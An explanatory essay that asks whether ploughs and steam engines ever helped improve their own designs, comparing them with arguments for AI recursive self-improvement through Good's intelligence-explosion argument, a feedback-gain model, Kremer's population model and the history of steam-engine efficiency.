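# Whether general-purpose technologies have ever improved their own design, and why AI is argued to be different

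## The claim, and what counts as improving one's own design

A general-purpose technology is one that much of the economy uses, that keeps getting better, and that prompts further inventions by its users. The steam engine, electricity and the computer are the standard examples. All three improved enormously, and the credit usually goes to the mechanics, engineers and scientists who saw what was wrong with one version and built the next.

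Artificial intelligence (AI) may not fit that account. AI systems can now do some of the research and engineering that goes into new AI systems, called AI R&D. If an AI system helps build a successor that is better at building the next one, the process is recursive self-improvement. It is "full" recursive self-improvement if it needs no human work. Whether older technologies ever did anything similar, and how much came of it, is a historical question, and people making claims about AI often take the answer for granted.

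In August 2025, MIT Technology Review contrasted AI with CRISPR, a gene-editing method, and fusion reactors, arguing that neither of those can improve itself. Later work on CRISPR fits this contrast fairly well. *A Synthetic Nuclease Boosts CRISPR Editing Efficiency* (Khedkar, 2026) describes how a group led by Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR, redesigned one of its DNA-cutting enzymes. The group used an AI model that proposes protein sequences expected to fold into a given three-dimensional shape. Some of the proposed mutations would have disrupted the enzyme's binding to its guide RNA and target DNA, so the researchers used evolutionary data to constrain parts of the sequence. They then screened candidates in bacteria, tested the best in plant and animal cells, and chose the variant that edited most efficiently with the fewest unintended cuts.

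The gene editor got better, but it did none of the redesigning. An AI model did some of it, and people did the rest and decided what "better" meant. Even in this small case, improving the design involved several jobs done by different parties.

### Good's argument

The case for expecting AI to do these jobs for itself goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. The reasoning of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, fits into five steps:

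1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

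Good moves from step 3 to step 4 in a single sentence. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) explains that, between these steps, each generation of machines must create more intelligent machines in turn. Step 5 also has a proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Quotations tend to omit this proviso, but Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We Ever Invent* includes it.

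Step 2 separates AI from the plough. Design is intellectual work, which a plough doesn't do, so improving a plough doesn't make it better at designing ploughs. Improving a machine that does intellectual work might make it better at designing machines, including machines like itself.

Gizmodo calls the argument a "simple and elegant proof", which is about right for steps 1 to 3. If people managed to design the machine, and it is better at design than they are, then with similar resources it should be able to design something at least slightly better than itself. Step 4, the explosion that Good thought would "unquestionably" follow, is less certain, because a line of machines can improve at every step and still not get far. If the first successor gains one unit of ability, the next half a unit, the next a quarter, and so on, every machine beats its predecessor but the total gain never passes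 two units. Hall makes a related point in *Self-improving AI* (2007). If people can eventually build an artificial mind equal to their own, that mind could build another equal, but it doesn't follow that either of them can improve without limit.

Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his argument is conditional and doesn't depend on that forecast. A greater limitation here is that it begins with a machine that already surpasses people at everything, and doesn't address weaker machines that do part of the design while people do the rest. Every historical case is of this weaker kind, and so are current AI systems. The idea has had serious defenders, and Thorstad (2024), who criticizes it in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, counts Chalmers, Nick Bostrom, Ray Solomonoff and Stuart Russell among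 them.

### Which technologies are general-purpose

The term "general-purpose technology" comes from economics. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General-Purpose Technologies* (1995) gave it three marks: it is pervasive, it has an inherent potential for technical improvement, and it has "innovational complementarities", meaning that progress in the technology makes its users' own research more productive. Jovanovic and Rousseau's *General Purpose Technologies* (2005) put the second condition more plainly by saying that the technology should get better over time and so keep lowering costs for its users.

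These economists require a general-purpose technology to keep improving, but they leave open who or what improves it. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, require that the technology "evolves in efficiency and range of use in its own right", which could be misread as requiring it to improve itself. They mean that the steam engine, for example, gets better as well as the mills and ships around it. An engine that engineers improve every year meets this requirement.

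The feedback loop that economists describe runs through markets. A better engine makes new uses worth inventing, the new uses bring in more buyers, and more buyers make it worth paying engineers to improve the engine again. The engine doesn't have to do any of the design work itself. According to the National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018), this interplay between a technology and its applications can sustain economic growth.

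Bekar and colleagues come closer to the question with the first of their six identifying characteristics of a general-purpose technology, which is that its parts support one another in several directions at once. In their example, engineers use computers to develop and produce new chips, which then go into better computers. They treat this as normal for general-purpose technologies. If they are right, contributing to one's own successor is not unique to AI, although they don't try to measure how large the contribution is.

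Economists disagree about how many technologies count as general-purpose. Some count only steam, electricity and information technology since the industrial revolution. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, in their book *Economic Transformations* (2005), count two dozen over about ten thousand years. The steam engine and the computer are on both lists. The plough is on neither, though Bekar and colleagues mention the heavy plough as a "signpost" that historians like to study. It is better seen as part of crop farming, and the longer list includes the domestication of plants. Machine tools (powered machines that cut metal to shape) are also on neither list, but Bekar and colleagues mention them when discussing electricity, because factories were rearranged once each tool had its own motor. Compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's code into instructions a processor can run, are part of computing.

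Little depends on these boundaries. Mokyr (2006), in his review of *Economic Transformations*, wondered why the wheel should qualify when the screw, the pulley and the ball bearing do not, and Bekar and colleagues concede that the difference is one of degree. Even a part of a general-purpose technology can contribute to its own next version, so ploughs, machine tools and compilers are all worth examining.

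The choice of unit matters much more. When a chip-design program helps lay out a new processor, computing has improved computing if the unit is "computing", but one product has improved another if the unit is the program. If the unit is as broad as "industry" or "the economy", everything improves itself, and the claim about AI is true but uninteresting. To compare the plough and AI fairly, we have to use similarly broad units for both and look at what each technology contributed to the next version of the same kind of thing.

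Whether an AI system has improved its "own" design can be hard to judge, as recent news shows. *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports a claim by Rikiya Takehi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his collaborators that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's large language model, repaired a known bug in a small language model. Astra reportedly did this by changing the small model's weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model), which raised its score on a maths test sixfold. The models that Astra altered were thousands of times smaller than Astra, so on a strict reading one AI system improved another, and Astra's own successor gained nothing. Some observers went on to imagine a model that edits itself.

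### Methods of invention

Some inventions are valuable mostly because they lead to other inventions. The economist Zvi Griliches described one in his 1957 study of hybrid corn, a breeding method that seed producers had to apply afresh to get a good variety for each region. Economists have since called this the invention of a method of invention, and the microscope is another example. Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern later argued that deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, may be both a method of invention and a general-purpose technology.

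Martin Baily and colleagues used three objects to draw the distinctions in a 2025 paper on generative AI, which produces text, images and code. The light bulb raised output as it spread, but the extra growth stopped once everyone had one. The dynamo, which generates electric current, stands for general-purpose technologies because it kept improving and set off a long series of inventions in factories and homes. The microscope stands for methods of invention because it made research more productive. They think generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope.

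A method of invention improves itself only if the things it helps people invent include better versions of the method. Microscopes led to a great deal of biology, but biology does little for the design of lenses, and the better corn that came from hybrid breeding did not make anyone better at breeding. Stated more carefully, then, the claim about AI is that it is a method of invention and that AI itself is one of the fields where it works. Doudna's enzyme illustrates AI's use as a method of invention, but only AI R&D can illustrate its use in improving AI.

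### Five ways to contribute to a successor

The claim that "AI can improve itself and a steam engine can't" lumps together several ways a technology might contribute to its next version, and it helps to distinguish five of them.

- *Support*: the technology feeds or pays the people who improve it. A plough that yields enough grain to keep a blacksmith in the village gives support.
- *Supply*: it provides power or materials for building its successor, as when a power station runs the factory that makes new generators.
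- *Fabrication*: it shapes, assembles or measures the parts of its successor. A lathe can cut the screw that will guide the next lathe.
- *Design work*: it calculates, searches for, writes or checks part of its successor's design. The use of computers in developing chips belongs here.
- *Direction*: it decides what should be changed and what counts as an improvement.

The list deliberately leaves out what makers learn when an artefact fails. When a ploughshare snaps in heavy clay, for example, the smith learns something and may make the next one thicker. Makers learn from the failures of every artefact, so if this counted as a contribution, every technology would have made one.

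The claim that older technologies depended on people to improve them is either plainly false or mostly true, depending on which of the five counts as improving one's own design. If support is enough, the claim is false of nearly any successful product, since revenue pays for the next model. If supply or fabrication is enough, heavy industry provides counterexamples. If a technology has to do design work, only technologies that process information can qualify, and MIT Technology Review's contrast of AI with CRISPR and fusion holds up well. A fusion reactor might one day power the laboratory that designs a better reactor, but that would still count as supply.

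If improving one's own design requires directing the work, it is not clear that present AI meets that standard either. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reported in 2026 that people still define the objectives, set the evaluation criteria and decide which problems are worth solving, while AI systems search within those limits. Good had noticed a similar division sixty years earlier, when he wrote that the machine had the advantage in routine calculation and man had it in imagination. Machines now do design work that goes far beyond routine calculation. But a system that writes most of its successor's code to a human specification is still working under someone else's direction, and calling this "self-improvement" hides the human role.

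Looser uses of the term also count work that doesn't improve the AI itself. Scientific American says self-improving computers are already here "in narrow domains", citing coding systems such as OpenAI's Codex, which built the writer a working website during a walk. This is good evidence that Codex can write software, but the website isn't part of Codex and doesn't make the next version better. Codex's coding counts as design work in the relevant sense only when engineers apply it to the software that trains and runs AI models.

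### How much a contribution is worth

A technology can contribute to its successor without improving it much. Programmers often write the next version of a text editor in the current version, but a new release with tidier menus hardly helps anyone write a better editor. How much a contribution helps therefore matters as well as what kind it is. Turing Post, a newsletter on AI, put this well in September 2026 when it made recursive self-improvement depend on whether today's gains make the next round of research more effective.

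The *feedback gain*, written k, measures how much further improvement one unit of improvement makes possible through the technology's own contribution. Suppose engineers make a design program 10% better, and using it instead of the old one makes the next version 5% better than it would otherwise have been. Then k is 0.5. If k stays the same, that 5% leads to another 2.5%, and so on, until the original 10% improvement grows to about 20%.

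In general, a first improvement of size 1 leads to k more, which leads to k² more, and the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

If T is the total, everything after the first term is k times the whole series, so T = 1 + kT, which gives T = 1/(1 − k) as long as k is below 1. The feedback adds about 11% to the first improvement when k = 0.1, doubles it when k = 0.5, and multiplies it by ten when k = 0.9. The machines that gained one unit, then a half, then a quarter had k = 0.5. At k = 1 the formula no longer applies, because each round adds as much as the last and the sum grows without limit. Above 1, each round adds more than the one before. Step 4 of Good's argument needs this condition but doesn't establish it.

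When k is below 1, the chain of improvements set off by any one advance levels off, but progress continues because people keep adding new improvements from outside. If k is 0.5 and engineers make advances at a steady rate, each advance ends up worth two, and progress settles at twice the pace it would have if k were 0.

The value of k also does not depend on how long each design cycle takes. A technology with k = 0.5 and a one-week design cycle would get nearly all of its doubling within two months, and during that time it might look like the start of an explosion. Few people would notice a technology with k = 1 and a thirty-year cycle, even though its improvement would have no ceiling. Fast progress over a short period is therefore weak evidence that k is high.

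The value of k also depends heavily on what would have happened anyway. If engineers would have found the same change by hand a month later, the technology contributed only a month's head start. Errors in estimating this matter little when k is small and a great deal when it is near 1. An increase of 0.05 raises the total from 2 to about 2.2 when k starts at 0.5, but from 10 to 20 when k starts at 0.9.

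k also need not stay constant. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* describes many levels at which an AI system might improve, from its hardware up to its central algorithm, and expects diminishing returns on each, although gains on different levels might multiply. It also warns that intelligence is hard to measure because it is not linear, which makes k hard to measure when the "unit of improvement" is a unit of intelligence. Improvement in older technologies is easier to measure, for example by the coal an engine burns for a given amount of work or the error in a screw thread. But nobody at the time recorded what the next version would have been like without the machine's help, so for ploughs and steam engines the evidence can at best show whether k was close to zero, clearly above it, or anywhere near 1.

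## Ploughs

Farmers have used ploughs for at least six thousand years, and the design has changed a good deal in that time. Ploughs do no design work themselves, so the questions are who designed the changes and whether existing ploughs helped them in some other way.

### From the ard to the heavy plough

The oldest plough, the ard, is a symmetrical tool that tears up the soil without turning much of it over. Andersen, Jensen and Skovsgaard (2013), in *The Heavy Plough and the Agricultural Revolution in Medieval Europe*, report that farmers in Mesopotamia were probably using it by 4000 BC or earlier. It suits the light, dry soils of the Mediterranean but works poorly in wet northern clay. The heavy plough can handle clay because its coulter cuts the soil vertically, its asymmetric share cuts it horizontally, and its mouldboard turns the cut strip over. Turning the soil buries weeds and manure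 and builds up ridges that drain the field. It also saved farmers from ploughing the same field a second time crosswise.

Nobody knows who designed the heavy plough. The historian Lynn White, who argued in 1962 that it transformed northern Europe, thought that Slavs may have introduced it and that it spread westward from the late sixth century. Others credit Germanic tribes. There may have been no single inventor. The historian Georges Comet, whom Andersen and colleagues quote, pictures a series of small additions. In his account, farmers first added a coulter and a wheeled carriage to the ard, which made it heavier. They could then lean on the carriage and tilt the ard to one side. The mouldboard and the asymmetric share came later and built in the lopsided cut that farmers could already make by tilting the ard.

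If Comet is right, farmers may have learned what a better plough should do by working with the old one. But users learn from any tool in this way. It was the farmer who tilted the plough, saw what that did to the soil and decided it was worth building into the next one.

The change was slow. The earliest furrows that might come from a heavy plough, at a settlement in northern Germany, date from the first century BC, but a skilled ploughman could have made them by tilting an ard. High-backed ridges, which only a heavy plough leaves, date from around AD 1000.

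### Jefferson's mouldboard

We can only guess how medieval farmers reasoned about ploughs, but Thomas Jefferson wrote his reasoning down. In a December 1794 letter to John Taylor, he described a mouldboard that combined two wedges at right angles. One points along the furrow and gradually raises the turf, and the other lies across the furrow and gradually turns it over. He held that a wedge meets the least resistance in both jobs.

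A little modern notation shows what this produces. Let x be the distance back from the front of the board, y the distance across it from the lower edge, and z the height. A simple surface that slopes in both directions is

z = cxy

where c is a constant. At the front, x is 0, so the board is flat and slides under the turf. Moving straight back at any fixed y, the height rises at a steady rate, which gives the first wedge. Cutting across at any fixed x gives a straight line with slope cx, which is the second wedge, and it gets steeper towards the back. If c is 1, the board leans at about 27 degrees half a unit back, 45 degrees at one unit and 63 degrees at two. The turf tips over without meeting a sudden bend. (The formula never gets past upright, and a working mouldboard has to, so it describes only the first part of the turn.)

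The surface of Jefferson's mouldboard is curved, but every line along it and every line across it is straight, so a carpenter can mark it out with a straightedge. This helps explain Jefferson's boast that even "the coarsest workman" could make it without varying it by a hair's breadth. In a letter quoted in Farm Collector, a magazine about old farm machinery, he wrote that the fault of all other mouldboards was that workmen copied them by eye, so no two were alike.

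Ploughs did contribute directly to making new ploughs in one way. Before Jefferson's method, an old mouldboard was the pattern for the new one, which is a weak form of fabrication. But copying passes a design on without improving it. Some accidental variations may have been better than the original, but a farmer had to notice and choose them. Jefferson's method, published in 1799 as *The Description of a Mould-Board of the Least Resistence*, removed this contribution because a carpenter with his instructions no longer needed an old mouldboard to copy.

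Jefferson claimed that mathematics proved his mouldboard perfect, "as far as perfection depends on mathematical principles". That qualification matters because he assumed that a wedge was best, and geometry alone can't determine how soil sticks to wood or how fast the wood wears. A correspondent told him that experts had judged the design "incapable of farther improvement", according to Monticello, the museum at his former home. Yet few farmers used it, because iron mouldboards were quickly replacing wooden ones. Monticello says Jefferson was casting his own in iron from 1814. So the next improvement came from a change of material, based on the knowledge of ironworkers.

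### More food, more people, more ideas

A better case for the plough depends on the people it feeds. Thomas Andersen told ScienceNordic, in *How the heavy plough changed the world*, that the heavy plough started "an upward spiral" in new areas. A better plough lets farmers grow more grain, which feeds more people, who have more ideas, including some for improving ploughs.

The economist Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this kind of spiral into a model of all human history. It has four steps:

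1. Output is A × p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is population and land is fixed. The exponent α is below 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less. So output per person falls as population rises.
2. Population grows when income per person is above a certain level, ȳ, and shrinks when it is below. It therefore settles at p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α)). If α is two-thirds, the outer exponent is 3, and technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people.
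3. Each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. So the growth rate of technology is g × p, where g is research productivity per person.
4. Putting these together, the growth rate of population is g × p/(1−α). Twice as many people means twice the growth rate.

This is much faster than ordinary exponential growth, because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, so infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years. Kremer mentions that Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this type in 1960 and concluded, presumably in jest, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

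Kremer's population estimates show growth speeding up, from under 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC to 0.037% between then and AD 1, and 0.073% between AD 1 and 1600. Across 37 periods, each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual growth. Growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has fallen since. Kremer attributes the fall to people having fewer children as they got richer. The spiral had depended on families using extra food to raise more children.

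He also considered whether technology might have sped up its own growth without any help from population. That version fits the long-run data only if doubling technology makes its growth rate eight times higher. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, and no such increase occurred. In a more general version, he estimated that doubling technology while population stayed constant would raise the yearly amount of new technology by about a third. But the growth rate would fall by about a third, because the new amount is a smaller share of a larger stock. So existing technology helps to produce more technology, but on these numbers progress keeps slowing unless population grows too.

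### The test on separated land masses

One of Kremer's tests uses the end of the last ice age. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and nearly ended contact between several land masses. If they started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more people, and their technology should have advanced faster. The table gives his figures for about 1500, just after Columbus restored contact, next to the densities his model yields when he sets it to match the Old World.

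| Region | Land (million km²) | People (millions) | People per km² | Model's density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38.43 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.69 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.0012–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming and cities, while people in mainland Australia hunted and gathered. Tasmanians lacked the mainland's spear-throwers and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of the four regions that remained inhabited falling in this order would be 1 in 24.

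That is suggestive, but it covers only four regions. Larger land masses also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which would produce the same order even if population had no effect on ideas. The model also gives the Americas a population density less than a sixth of Kremer's own estimate.

### How good the population figures are

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argues that the evidence from population growth is weaker still. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He thinks a single jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution explains the record at least as well as a long acceleration does. It is hard to tell the two apart with Kremer's main regression, because even a history with no growth before 1700 and steady growth afterwards would show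 faster growth at higher populations. Garfinkel also suspects that the model overstates how much premodern growth came from innovation.

Most of Kremer's figures come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, finds that the atlas's numbers before 1500 are little more than guesses for most countries. McEvedy and Jones preferred totals that fitted a smooth exponential curve, though Kremer pointed out that this would count against his model if anything. More seriously, they often estimated a population from what they thought the local economy could support. Figures made this way can't test whether technology limited population, because McEvedy and Jones assumed that it did when they made them.

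*Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid, Robinson and Kelly) uses radiocarbon dates to estimate prehistoric population growth. It finds a long-term rate of 0.04% a year, or a doubling about every 1,700 years, and societies that were taking up farming grew no faster than foragers of the same period. If farming itself didn't speed up population growth, it is hard to be confident that a better plough did. However, one person who replied to Garfinkel's post distrusts radiocarbon estimates for these transitions, because when people change how they live, the remains they leave behind change too.

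Kremer still has defenders. The same reply points out that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, where the data are better, and Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* judges the older record a reasonable though ambiguous fit to Kremer's curve. The case for the plough requires only that better ploughs led to more people, not that the whole curve is right, and there is more direct evidence of this for the heavy plough.

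### What the heavy plough did for medieval Europe

Andersen and colleagues compared 268 European regions between AD 500 and 1300, stopping before the Black Death. Only regions with fertile clay soil stood to gain much from the heavy plough, so the researchers measured whether those regions grew more than the others after the plough had spread. If towns in clay regions grew by five units after AD 1000 and towns elsewhere grew by four, the researchers would attribute the difference of one unit to the plough, because anything that helped every region equally cancels out.

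Andersen, Jensen and Skovsgaard estimate that the heavy plough caused about a tenth of the growth in towns and population density during the High Middle Ages. As a check, they repeated the analysis with land suited to potatoes, which Europe did not yet have, and found no significant effect. The European data probably contain measurement errors, so they also assembled better data for Danish counties, where clay soil was again associated with more urban growth. The published version, *The heavy plow and the agricultural revolution in Medieval Europe* (2016), puts the Danish result first and reports a similar one for Europe. The method still cannot separate the plough's effect from that of anything else that favoured clay soils at the same time.

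These results allow a very rough estimate of the feedback gain. Kremer's figures have Europe growing from 36 million people in 1000 to 79 million in 1300. A tenth of that increase is about 4 million people, or 5% of the population in 1300. If everyone was equally likely to have ideas, as Kremer assumes, the heavy plough accounted for about 5% of Europe's new ideas by then, including its ideas about ploughs. If Europeans improved the plough over the next few centuries by as much again as the heavy plough had improved on the ard, the heavy plough would account for about 5% of that improvement, making k about 0.05. Each input could be well off, and Kremer's model would give a higher figure over a longer period, but only very large errors would bring it anywhere near 1.

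Even this small contribution was hardly specific to ploughs. Andersen and colleagues chose potatoes for their check because earlier research had found that the crop strongly affected population and urban growth once it reached Europe. Potatoes and ploughs both support inventors by helping to feed them, but nobody would say that potatoes help to design ploughs. The extra people could just as well think about ships or clocks, and a better plough did not make people better at thinking about ploughs. Someone who treats people and their tools as one improving system can still call the spiral self-improvement, but within that system people did all of the designing.

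## Steam engines

Ploughs contributed to later ploughs mainly by feeding people. Steam engines could contribute to later engines more directly, because they drained coal mines, blew air into iron furnaces and powered metal-cutting machines, which helped supply the materials and parts engine builders needed. Their progress is also easier to follow than the plough's, because engineers were already measuring it in the eighteenth century.

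### From Newcomen to the Cornish engine

Engineers measured an engine's efficiency by its *duty*, the number of pounds of water it could raise one foot on a bushel of coal. An engine that lifts 1,000 pounds of water 60 feet, and does this 100 times on one bushel, has a duty of 6 million foot-pounds.

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 filled a cylinder with steam and then sprayed cold water into it. The steam condensed and left a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. At first someone had to work the valves by hand. According to Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844), a boy who was tired of staying in the engine house made the engine work its own valves. If the story is true, the engine contributed to this improvement only in that tending it was tedious.

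The cold spray wasted fuel because it cooled the cylinder at every stroke, and some of the next steam went into reheating it. Around 1770 the engineer John Smeaton kept Newcomen's principle but improved the engine's proportions by experiment. His engines did more work per unit of coal than Newcomen's, but less than James Watt's. Watt had repaired a model Newcomen engine at Glasgow University and noticed how much steam it used. In 1769 he patented an engine that reduced this waste by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so that the cylinder could stay hot.

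Richard Trevithick, a Cornish engineer, competed with Watt. Wilton, in *The Design of Bull's Direct Action Steam Pumping Engine*, describes a 1798 pumping engine by Trevithick and William Bull. Its cylinder sat upside down over the mine shaft, so it did not need Watt's heavy beam. Trevithick soon moved on to engines that used steam well above atmospheric pressure.

High pressure saves fuel if the steam has room to expand. Suppose steam enters the cylinder at pressure p for the first quarter of the stroke. A valve then closes, and the trapped steam pushes the piston the rest of the way. If V is the full volume of the cylinder, and the pressure falls in proportion as the steam spreads out, the work done in one stroke is

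pV/4 + (pV/4) × ln 4 ≈ 0.6 pV

Letting in steam for the whole stroke would give pV of work but use four times as much steam, so expansion gets about 2.4 times as much work from each pound of steam. (A real engine gains less, because it loses heat and works against some pressure on the other side of the piston.) Watt described the idea in a letter of 1769 and patented it in 1782. But he used steam at low pressure, which pushes only weakly after expanding fourfold. Cornish engineers combined expansion with high pressure.

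*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003) gives the pounds of coal that engines burned per horsepower at each stage. The paper labels the figures as pounds per year, but they make sense only as pounds per hour. One horsepower-hour is 1.98 million foot-pounds and a Cornish bushel of coal weighed 94 pounds, so an engine that burns c pounds per horsepower-hour has a duty of about 186/c million foot-pounds per bushel.

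| Engine | Coal per horsepower-hour | Duty (million foot-pounds per bushel) |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen | 30 lb | 6 |
| Watt | 12.5 lb | 15 |
| High pressure, mid-19th century | 5 lb | 37 |
| Very high pressure, early 20th century | 2 lb | 93 |

On these figures, duty doubled about every fifty years. Reported duty rose much faster in Cornwall, from around 20 million in 1810 to around 90 million in 1840. However, pumping engines and mill engines aren't strictly comparable, and the typical Cornish engine did worse than the best ones.

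People worked out the condenser, the use of steam's expansion and the move to high pressure. They could study earlier engines, as farmers had studied old ploughs. But at John Wilkinson's ironworks, engines also supplied power and materials for building new ones.

### Wilkinson's mill and furnaces

Watt's engine needed a more accurate cylinder than Newcomen's. Newcomen could seal a badly fitting piston with a layer of water on top, but water leaking into Watt's hot cylinder would have cooled it. An oily seal replaced the water, a change Pole lists among the improvements to the engine, but it could not make up for a misshapen cylinder. Watt's early hammered-iron cylinders were out of round and leaked, and for about four years he found nobody who could make a good one.

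In 1774 Wilkinson patented a way of boring cannon in which the gun turned while the cutting tool moved forward. According to Pee and Hawes (1988), the patented machine may have bored the cylinder for Watt's prototype. Wilkinson bored the later cylinders on a larger machine at Bersham in north Wales, which he never patented, although people often credit the patented machine with those too. A steam cylinder is open at both ends, so Wilkinson could run a stiff bar through it and support the bar on both sides. The cutter then made a straight, round hole instead of following the irregularities of the casting. Watt told Smeaton that a 72-inch cylinder would be out by no more than the thickness of a thin sixpence at its worst point.

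The Science Museum Group's *Cast iron boring bar and boring head* dates the Bersham mill to about 1775 and holds that the success of Watt's engine depended entirely on a steam-tight fit between piston and cylinder. Pee and Hawes's dates show how engines then came back into the process:

1. In 1776 Watt supervised the building of an engine with a 38-inch cylinder at Wilkinson's New Willey ironworks in Shropshire. It was the second production model, and it blew air directly into both of Wilkinson's furnaces there.
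2. From 1777 another engine at New Willey pumped water onto a wheel, which drove a boring mill.
3. From 1778 Wilkinson was supplying iron pipes and steam-engine parts to France, and New Willey made many of these goods.
4. In 1787 a third engine drove a boring mill directly. Wilkinson had apparently built it without a licence from Watt's firm.

A boring mill made engines possible, an engine helped make iron, some of the works' output went into engine parts, and engines drove boring mills. *Industrial Revolution*, a guide to a microfilm collection of engine drawings, lists other engines for boring and turning among those made for Wilkinson's works at Bradley between 1780 and 1791.

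The circle is looser than it sounds, however, because Bersham and New Willey were separate works, and iron from the steam-blown furnaces did not necessarily go into the cylinders that Bersham bored. Steam also played little or no part in making the first accurate cylinders, which owed more to water power and to the demand for cannon. A stream still drove the boring machinery at Bersham in 1795, and a sale notice for the works in 1813 mentioned no steam engine, though an older engine may have pumped water back above the wheel in dry weather.

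In the terms used for ploughs, the engines provided supply by powering the furnaces and the mills. This was especially useful at New Willey, where the brook was barely adequate. Wilkinson's older furnace nearby had closed in 1774, probably in part because it ran short of water in dry seasons. But a cylinder's accuracy came from the mill. Casting it from steam-blown rather than water-blown iron didn't make it more accurate or make the engine burn less coal. Steam power made it easier to build more engines, and perhaps cheaper ones, but better engines still needed new ideas from people like Watt.

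Steam engines indirectly affected the mills that bored their cylinders. Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industrial history, credits the demand for accurate engine cylinders with major advances in boring. Economists expect this kind of market feedback from a general-purpose technology.

### Draining the mines that fuelled them

Pumping created a second feedback loop. Mines took in more water as they got deeper, and a Newcomen engine could drain it so that miners could reach more coal. Some of that coal fuelled the engine, and the rest was available for other engines and for ironworks. Cornish Mining WHS's *Engineers and inventors* reports that coal mines across Britain adopted Newcomen engines rapidly. The engines were much harder to establish in Cornwall, where the mines produced tin and copper, and coal had to come from Wales by sea. Pole says the county had only one engine around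 1740.

This circle probably greatly increased the number of engines, but it may have done little for their efficiency, or even held it back. An engine at a colliery could burn coal that cost its owner very little, so an inefficient engine was good enough. The textile towns of northern England also had cheap coal. Nuvolari, in *Data for engineering design*, quotes the engineer John Farey complaining of their "state of apathy as to consumption of fuel", and finds that most of Britain preferred Watt's low-pressure engine until at least the late 1840s. The big savings came first in Cornwall, where coal was expensive. If engines had made coal cheap there too, Cornish mine owners would have had less reason to pay for better engines.

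### Learning from running engines

Engineers had two ways to learn much more from a running engine than they could by watching it. Watt's firm developed the first, the *indicator*, in the 1790s. It was a small cylinder connected to the main one, with its own piston and a spring. Steam pressure pushed the small piston against the spring and moved a pencil, while a sheet of paper moved back and forth in time with the engine. The pencil drew a closed loop that showed the pressure in the main cylinder against its volume.

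The area inside the loop is the work the steam did in one cycle. If the average difference in pressure is 10 pounds per square inch on a piston of 1,000 square inches, the net force is 10,000 pounds. Over an 8-foot stroke that makes 80,000 foot-pounds, and 12 working strokes a minute give 960,000 foot-pounds a minute, or about 29 horsepower. Engineers could also see from the loop's shape at what point in the stroke the engine was losing work. If a valve opened late, for example, pressure stayed high in the cylinder when it should have dropped.

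The second was a monthly publication, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which Cornish mine owners began sponsoring in 1811. Joel Lean, a respected mine engineer, compiled it. It listed the duty, technical details and operating procedures of each pumping engine it covered in the county. Lean calculated duty from the size of the pumps, the coal burned and the number of strokes, which a counter in a locked box recorded.

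The reports were valuable because nobody had a theory that could predict how a new engine would perform. In 1838 an engineer named G. H. Palmer used the accepted theory of heat to calculate that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million. He concluded that the higher figures reported in Cornwall broke the laws of nature. The theory was wrong, but Cornish engineers couldn't have explained why. According to Nuvolari, they compared existing engines, made small changes to the best designs, and watched how the new versions held up. The engines ran day and night at high pressure, so some faults appeared only after long use.

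Nuvolari calls this "collective invention", a term he takes from the economist Robert Allen for rival firms sharing what they learn. Investors usually held shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved across the district. Engineers worked on one-off contracts and could advertise their skill through a high duty in the *Reporter*. Efficiency rose quickly from about 1811 to 1846 and then ran into diminishing returns.

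Nuvolari also cites patents as evidence of sharing. Cornwall's share of British steam-engine patents fell from 9.38% in 1698–1812 to 0.89% in 1813–1852, when its engineers led the field. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cornwall had 12 patents in the first period's 115 years and 9 in the second's 40, so its yearly rate roughly doubled. Its share fell because steam patenting grew much faster elsewhere.

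Individual cases are more convincing. Arthur Woolf patented a two-cylinder engine in 1804 and later asked Cornish mines for a share of their fuel savings, but most waited to use it until the patent ran out in 1818. He didn't patent an important valve he invented in 1823. Samuel Grose introduced a way of insulating engines in 1826 and did not patent it, against a friend's advice. In the early 1840s James Sims's patented engine had the second-best duty in the *Reporter*, but other engineers avoided it.

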